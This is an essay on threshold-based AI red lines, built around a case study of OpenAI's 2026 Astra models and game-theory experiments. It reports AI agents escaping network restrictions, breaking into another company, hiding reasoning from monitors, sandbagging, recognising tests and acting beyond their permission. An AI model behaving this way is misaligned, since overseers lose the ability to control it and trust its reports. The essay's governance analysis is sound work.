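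OpenAI says it slowed down because developing and testing models inside the company becomes more dangerous as the models improve, and because it wanted time to raise its standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has signed the *Global Call*, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar models from other developers. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI would have faced pressure to slow down even without a written threshold, because its agents had just broken into another company.

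### Who measured and who judged

OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is the strongest evidence that it took the threshold seriously, because it could have concluded from the test results that Astra was not Critical.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system's core. The experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full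 control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The outside testing company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI could have argued against a Critical rating on the grounds that two successes in its own laboratory did not amount to "many" systems, but it chose the stricter reading. This may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems, because a Critical rating also advertises a powerful product.

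The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters and bans users it catches, so the true risk could be much lower. Readers cannot tell from the published refusal rate alone whether the risk is low enough.

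OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same test and placed decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September the company added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test.

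Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could also underperform in tests without detection and sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage, though OpenAI found this only by instructing the model to misbehave. OpenAI considers Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall.

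Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the British AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out simulated attacks on a target's software suppliers that nobody had authorised. The institute's result and OpenAI's can both be right, since they come from different tests, but the institute's finding makes it harder to treat "our most aligned model to date" as settled.

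Outsiders could check parts of OpenAI's case, but they could not repeat the attacks on the browser and the operating system, because OpenAI withheld the product names and methods to protect software that might still have the flaws. Its framework provides for outside tests only if the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI itself decided how much remaining risk was acceptable.

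### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission.

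Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from quitting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models. Persistence makes an agent a more valuable product, so OpenAI gave up something its customers would have wanted.

This decision was based on how GPT-6 Astra's successor behaved, not on a new capability threshold. Astra had already reached Critical and was on sale. A red line that measured only capabilities would have treated the two models alike. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark for behaviour that would let outsiders see how far the successor fell short, or whether a later version had improved.

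OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, weeks after the decision, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. By then OpenAI had also begun to require safety cases, and a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

### The pause after 20 September

An incident on 20 September tested another of OpenAI's commitments. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

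According to the August statement, OpenAI had aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The alert in this case was on time. An agent escaping its network restrictions surely should count as one of the most serious cases, and if it did, staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop the run.

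This comparison was possible only because OpenAI had published a time limit and then disclosed how long it took. The word "sufficient" does not allow such a comparison. The commitment still had some use despite the delay, since monitoring caught the agent quickly and the company went on to impose a much broader pause. In May, by contrast, OpenAI staff had noticed agents misusing an internal service, and the problem had continued until July.

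OpenAI has also estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The monitoring and the delayed training are a real burden, though a company of OpenAI's size could evidently bear it for a few months.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A company can also change a commitment before having to act on it. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

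The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful rivals will take the lead. The reply is that a promise that lapses when rivals get close offers no protection in a race, when people need it most. Both points have some force, and together they suggest that a single company's pledge to stop was never likely to last unless its competitors made similar pledges.

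OpenAI's framework deals with the same problem less drastically. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI did not rely on this exception when it announced Astra's release.

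Anthropic still rates its models and has held some of them back. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, treats Claude Opus 5 as over its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and has paused some training in 2026. But it had dropped the pledge nine months before November, when it told investors that it had met its threshold for the pace of AI research. The old wording might have forced the company to argue publicly that its safeguards were adequate or stop, so its removal left outsiders with less to hold the company to.

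Anthropic has been firmer about two limits on how customers may use its models. Its $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted their use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the organisers of the *Global Call*, the company refused to drop either restriction in early 2026. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Checking whether Anthropic had given way required no model testing, only seeing whether the restrictions were still in the contract. One company's conduct is weak evidence, but it fits the general advantage of red lines on use, which are easier to state and defend in public than thresholds on test scores.

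### Other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that run their most capable models on their own computers, so they can restrict or withdraw a model after release. Their behaviour may not be a good guide to how other developers would behave.

Google's adoption of stricter precautions on biology in 2025 further suggests that a company will act before it has proof of danger. Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track, but this shows only that rivals read one another's policies. xAI has signed the White House accord, but its internal standards are not due until January 2027.

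So far, there is more evidence of what Chinese developers intend to do than of what they have done. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI calls for suspending development or release at its red line. Z.ai, which made the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, has signed the *Global Call* as an organisation. The real test for a developer like Z.ai would be whether it withheld a finished model that had failed. It could not release the model with its strongest functions restricted, as OpenAI did with Astra, because users could remove the restrictions from an open-weight model.

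### How far the lesson carries to states

The OpenAI case gives some support to light commitments. The company noticed that a model was approaching a threshold it had written years earlier, disclosed this within a day, and accepted delays and higher costs. Governments could reasonably hope for similar conduct when companies must add safeguards that take a few weeks. The case provides no evidence about whether companies would accept a halt lasting years, because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient less than a month after the disclosure.

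The wording would also be much harder to rely on between states. Suppose a treaty had contained OpenAI's rule, and on 1 September the US government had certified both that Astra was over the line and that its safeguards were good enough. Chinese officials could have read the system card, but they would have had no agreed standard for judging the safeguards and no way to repeat the most important tests, so they would have had to take the US government's word. US officials would have been just as suspicious of a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model.

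A treaty would be harder to weaken than a company policy. Anthropic could drop its pledge on its own, and OpenAI could start rewriting its framework after it suspected that Astra was Critical but before it had confirmed this. A government would normally need the other parties' consent to change a treaty, or would have to withdraw openly. A badly chosen threshold would also be harder to correct in a treaty, so negotiators would want a procedure, controlled by no single party, for updating the tests.

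Companies also face pressure to announce that they have reached a threshold. OpenAI had customers to reassure, employees who could raise concerns, and journalists asking about the attack on Hugging Face. A military laboratory that reached the same threshold in secret might have few of these reasons to announce it.

Negotiators who borrow from these frameworks should therefore agree in advance on what safeguards a model needs at the threshold and who outside the developer will judge them. OpenAI did not decide what safeguards were needed until it had a nearly finished model to release, and it judged them itself.

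## The arguments for and against light commitments tied to thresholds

Under both the company frameworks and the proposals for a first agreement, developers may carry on freely until a model reaches a set level of danger. Some critics think this would stop AI too late, and others want no international rule at all.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the danger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind light commitments in 2023, explains it in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He calls them if-then commitments, and both states and companies can adopt them.

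Karnofsky's main example concerns an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause earlier, when tests showed a model getting close to the threshold.

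Two governments can sign up to this rule without agreeing about the future of AI. Suppose one expects such a model next year and the other thinks nobody will ever build one. The first would expect real protection soon, while the second would expect only to pay for some testing.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a similar case, describing red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It notes that rivals negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. It also cites the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller states achieved without the largest military powers. Those two bans are a less encouraging precedent for AI, because an agreement without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

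Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about how large a safety margin to set. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model. A government that expects disaster will therefore want the rule to apply long before a model reaches the feared level, while a sceptical government will regard most such early triggers as false alarms. Still, a dispute over a margin is easier to settle than one over the future of AI, because negotiators can agree on a margin between the two positions.

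### The case for waiting until a threshold

Below the threshold, a light commitment requires little of developers beyond running the tests. The burden above it depends on whether adequate safeguards exist. The OECD essay argues that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody fully understands how these models reach their decisions, and a low average failure rate is not enough because attackers search for the rare request that gets past a safeguard. If the essay is right, a strict rule would amount to a ban above the threshold.

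Rivals may accept the same rule because it applies equally to all of them. In practice, however, the leading country reaches a threshold first and bears the burden first. A country that is behind worries that the leader will set the threshold just after building the required safeguards. Both are more likely to accept a threshold that no country has reached, but AI companies have already reached several obvious ones.

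Light commitments also leave room for beneficial development, since a model that helps doctors read scans does not come near a threshold for weapons. This advantage is smaller where the same skill has good and bad uses, as in virology or network security. Karnofsky hopes that people will stop arguing about whether open-weight models are good or bad and ask which capabilities would make one too dangerous to publish. He also thinks that some risks might justify safeguards on a closed model but not giving up all the benefits of an open one, so the two might need different thresholds.

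Finally, a threshold gives people a clear point to prepare for. Testers know what to look for, and engineers know what their safeguards must withstand. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready for its next level of capability. A clear threshold could also help each government trust that the others will stop in the same place. Economists have studied this effect with models and experiments.

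### When one more step is worth the risk

Suppose ten states are developing AI, and each further step is worth 1 to the state that takes it. If their combined steps pass some danger point, a catastrophe follows and every state loses 20.

If every state knows where the danger point is, stopping there is stable, because a state that took one more step would gain 1 and lose 20. But a state that expects another to cross anyway gains nothing by holding back, so each state still needs some assurance that the others will stop.

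Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere within the next 40 steps. The next step has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing it:

expected cost to the state taking the step = 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5

expected cost to all ten states = 10 × 0.5 = 5

The state taking the step gains 1 and expects to lose 0.5, so it continues. The ten states together expect to lose 5 for a gain of 1. The other nine reason the same way, and if all ten take a step, each gains 1 and expects to lose 5.

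The states do eventually stop, but late. After 20 safe steps the danger point must lie within the remaining 20, and the expected cost of another step has risen to 1, which cancels the gain. By then, however, there was a 50% chance that they had already caused the catastrophe. Self-interest alone stops a state early enough only if the range of uncertainty is small:

largest range at which a state stops = cost of catastrophe ÷ gain from a step = 20 ÷ 1 = 20 steps

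The model also shows why governments that disagree about the danger will disagree about halting AI. A government that thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger point exists would estimate the expected loss from a step at 0.5 across all ten states. That is less than the gain of 1, so the government would oppose a halt even if it cared about the other nine states as much as itself.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

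In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested a similar model on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They did not tell the students that the experiment was meant to help understand climate talks. But they consider the results relevant to any dangerous threshold.

The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, with ten chips available at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip in the pool paid every member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost money. This loss represented a catastrophe, which players could prevent by buying chips, much as a state would by giving up a profitable step. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

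In the basic version, each student lost €15 if the group missed a threshold of 150 chips. A fair share of 15 chips cost a student €6. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold, and in each of the other two, a single student broke a pledge badly enough to cause the failure. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the exact loss, only that it would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded.

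In the other versions, the threshold could be from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel on a computer set it after everyone had contributed. All 20 of these groups suffered the catastrophe. For 16 it was certain before the wheel turned, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed contributing about 166 chips on average, more than groups that knew it, but contributed fewer than 80. Governments that sign ambitious declarations without a threshold may be behaving similarly.

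The groups that did not know the size of the loss cooperated just as well as those that did. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, since governments may never agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. But they would need to know much more precisely where the danger begins.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how precisely the threshold must be known for groups to cooperate, using five versions of the game with 500 students. Their theory predicted that groups would cooperate if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 15.8 chips. This figure is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, the net cost to a student of each additional expensive chip, and corresponds to the 20 steps in the example above.

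| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. When the range was 10 chips, each of the six groups that were not certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance of success. When it was 20 chips, every group failed. The results in the top and bottom rows match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share these groups and should not count as independent evidence.

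Governments would make a series of decisions, and they might learn more about the danger as they went along. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Players who failed to reach the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

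If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 90% of the groups that knew it would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain throughout. The success rate would have been 40% for groups whose warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and 70% for those whose warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132. With ten groups in each version, the improvement to 70% could be due to chance, but the narrower warning clearly increased what people paid in the second half of the game.

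AI evaluations are a long way from this precision. After ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, the true success rate could still fall anywhere within a very wide range, and nobody knows what rate would lead to a catastrophe. Better testing is worthwhile, but for some years it is unlikely to make the danger clear enough that anyone would stop out of self-interest. However, Hurlstone and colleagues note earlier research in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so talking about a dangerous threshold may help even when nobody can locate it.

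These games involved small sums and no penalties, and most players had nothing at stake beyond the session. Real governments can inspect, threaten and reward one another. They may also care about being ahead of a rival, a motive that the games leave out and that would make cooperation harder.

### Whether an agreed line can supply the certainty

States can choose a threshold even if scientists cannot find the real one. Everybody would then know exactly where to stop. In the experiments' terms, states would replace a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 with one at 150.

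However, no disaster follows automatically when a state crosses a line that diplomats chose. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a purely political one would not be credible. In the example with ten states, one step past an agreed line brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.5, the same as if no line had been drawn.

A state gains 0.5 on balance by crossing a red line, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.5 would deter it if punishment were certain. That is far less than the loss of 20 from a catastrophe. If inspectors detect only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 1, and if they detect a fifth, it has to exceed 2.5.

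The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the *Global Call* cites as a success, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined. Barrett and Dannenberg also describe a treaty that reduced oil pollution by setting a technical standard for tankers. The standard became more attractive to each country as more adopted it. A common AI test could work in the same way if large markets accepted only models that had passed it.

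A lighter requirement needs a smaller penalty. Suppose a state may take the next step if it adds safeguards that remove the danger and cost 0.3. It gains 0.7 with the safeguards and expects to gain 0.5 without them, so it has reason to comply even if nobody is watching. If the safeguards cost 0.8, it gains only 0.2 by complying, so the penalty has to exceed 0.3. A state that must stop altogether gains nothing by complying, so the penalty has to exceed 0.5. This is perhaps the best argument for light commitments, but it depends on safeguards that work. If they removed only half the danger, they would have to cost less than 0.25 for a state to add them willingly.

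An agreed line backed by inspections and a penalty can therefore provide most of the certainty that the experiments suggest is needed, but a declaration alone probably cannot.

### How a threshold can fail

A model may cross a line before anyone notices. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people might have promised in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that AI models have since done this or come close, so companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. This is a useful warning that people get used to things they once feared. But a line set early can also be badly drawn, like the one on self-replication that weak models had crossed by 2024.

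More frequent tests and a wider safety margin reduce the risk that a model passes a dangerous level before anyone notices. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between tests six months apart. A model that tests just below half the dangerous level could therefore pass that level before the next test, so a rule that requires action at the halfway point could take effect too late. Testing every four months would be enough at that rate, but might not be if progress sped up.

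Developers may also race up to the threshold. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* discusses a proposed treaty based on if-then commitments, and a critic in it objects that the treaty amounts to a "race to the brink" and a hope of stopping there. The experiments lend this objection some support. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips contributed 151 on average. In the game with early warnings, paying $132 would have guaranteed safety after the narrower warning, but only 20% of groups paid that much.

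The reply is that companies are racing anyway, and a line at least gives them somewhere to stop. If the line is set with a safety margin, developers who race up to it would still be reasonably safe. Intermediate targets may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups that had to reach a target halfway through the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one. For AI, this suggests that the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice should themselves require some action.

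Parties may redefine a threshold when they get near it, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause suggests. A complete ban on changing thresholds would be a mistake, because Karnofsky expects many of today's tests and safeguards to look badly designed within a year or two. An agreement could make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen one, and bar a government from voting on changes while one of its own developers has a model under test.

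Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which releases a company if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for a company that cannot control its rivals. But it could destroy an agreement between two governments that distrust each other, because each could claim that the other was about to cheat. A treaty would need to require evidence and notice before a party could leave.

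A short list of forbidden capabilities may lead people to assume that everything else is safe. Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments do not suit harm that builds up through many small incidents. AI-written fraud, for example, could grow steadily for years without any model crossing a threshold. The greatest risk may also be one nobody has thought of. Karnofsky replies that some safeguards work against many dangers, since protecting a model from theft is useful whatever the thief wants it for. Governments could also keep reporting incidents that fall outside the list, and not treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe.

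The opposite worry is that an early line will block useful work to prevent a danger that never arrives. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The paper responds that a single breakthrough could produce human-level AI within a few months of training, which would leave no time to negotiate. A light commitment is a fair answer to LeCun, because it would restrict developers very little until AI reached the threshold. It is a weaker answer to biologists, because AI companies already block their harmless requests.

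### The alternatives

Governments could instead halt development, slow it down or require companies to publish more. The table compares what each approach would have required in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks.

| Approach | What OpenAI would have had to do | What governments must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Light commitment | Keep Astra unreleased until outsiders approved its safeguards | The threshold, the test and the safeguards |
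| Halt | Stop training more capable models long before Astra | That the danger justifies giving up the benefits |
| Coordinated slowdown | Take longer between models, along with its competitors | How fast is too fast, and how to measure it |
| Transparency duties | Publish its tests and safeguards, as it largely did | What companies must publish, and what they may keep secret |

### Halting development

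The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which amounts to a halt for frontier developers. A halt has considerable public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

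A halt avoids the main weaknesses of a light commitment. Nobody has to recognise the danger point, because everyone stops well before it. Developers cannot race towards the limit, because it is set below what they have already reached. Inspectors can count chips and operations, which are easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive. If the danger point could be anywhere in the next 40 steps and no safeguards worked, stopping at once would be the right choice for the ten states together.

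A halt would sacrifice benefits from the first day, including medical and scientific progress that might never have caused any harm. It would also require states to agree that the danger is serious enough, which light commitments do not. Cheating would be more tempting under a halt, since a single secret project could overtake everyone who had stopped. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely and that safeguards will fail should still prefer a halt, and see light commitments as useful mainly for developing the inspections it would need.

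### Slowing down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want mechanisms ready for later use and are not asking anyone to slow down now. The letter is therefore compatible with light commitments, which need many of the same tools.

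Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories want governments involved because many AI leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The ten states face the same problem when they do not know where the danger lies.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he fears powerful agents acting against their developers' intentions could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

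His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law restricts such cooperation. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A pacing rule works better than thresholds when capabilities advance faster than safeguards. Suppose models take four months to move from one dangerous level to the next, but engineers need eight months to build the safeguards for the higher level. Under a light commitment, developers reach the higher level after four months and then wait another four with finished models they badly want to release. Under a pacing rule, they take eight months to reach it, and testers can study every model along the way.

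Extra time is useful only if people use it to learn where the danger lies or improve safeguards. Deciding how fast is too fast is also hard, since even Anthropic and its outside reviewers could not settle whether AI had doubled the company's pace. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about dangers inside the laboratories.

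Critics also question the plan's motives and ambition. A slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. By contrast, Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and worries that its race to build powerful AI pushes others to race. That post responds to Amodei's second essay, published in November, which sets out five principles for legislation that he presents as a minimum.

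China is the greatest obstacle to a worldwide slowdown. Amodei insists that a slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper Global Times accused supporters of the call of wanting to preserve an American monopoly. Whatever Amodei intended, a country that is behind has little reason to slow down if its rival is also trying to keep it behind.

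### Transparency without prohibitions

Transparency laws require companies to disclose how they test their models and what they find, but do not forbid any model. In January 2026 Amodei called such legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These laws impose little burden, need no agreed threshold and give governments the information to set one later. AI researchers who are sceptical of red lines often prefer them too.

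The weakness of transparency laws is that nothing has to happen after a company publishes an alarming result. Customers and investors may react, but they may also see a dangerous model as an impressive one. The experiments also suggest that much better information may not be enough, since no group avoided catastrophe even when the range of possible thresholds was narrowed from 100 chips to 20. Information from transparency laws would probably improve decisions gradually, but it is unlikely to make competitors stop unless it becomes very precise or a rule attaches consequences to it.

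Transparency therefore works best as the first stage of a light commitment. Governments could require disclosure now and attach duties to particular results once several institutes can reproduce those results. But governments may never reach the second stage. Amodei recommended transparency in January and called for a slowdown in September, which shows how quickly a sensible first step can seem insufficient.

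### The American objection to international rules

President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" applies to all of these proposals except purely national transparency laws. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

If the leader in AI gains a lasting advantage, a step is worth much more than 1. Suppose it is worth 5. A state would then expect to gain 4.5 by crossing an agreed line, and a penalty that was adequate before would be nine times too small. Even a modest safeguard could be a serious disadvantage if the delay made a country lose its lead. An American official might add that courts and journalists would pressure US companies to obey the rules while a rival could cheat in secret, and might object to giving foreign officials any say over the country's most valuable industry.

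This argument is weaker against a reciprocal light commitment than against a halt, because the United States would lose nothing below the threshold and Chinese developers would have to meet the same requirements above it. If the leader's advantage is valuable, Americans should also want assurance that China will not gain it by skipping safeguards. A lead also offers no protection against an AI system that its developer cannot control.

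The US government has also restricted models because of what they can do. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. American companies therefore already face something like a capability threshold, but their Chinese competitors do not. An international rule could correct this imbalance, although officials would lose some discretion over individual cases.

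The US government fears that a rule would end its lead over China, while the Chinese government fears that it would make that lead permanent. A halt would keep China behind, and a slowdown combined with chip restrictions could widen the gap. A threshold should be easier for China to accept because it lets a country that is behind catch up to that point. For the same reason, American negotiators would probably insist on proof that Chinese developers stop there too.
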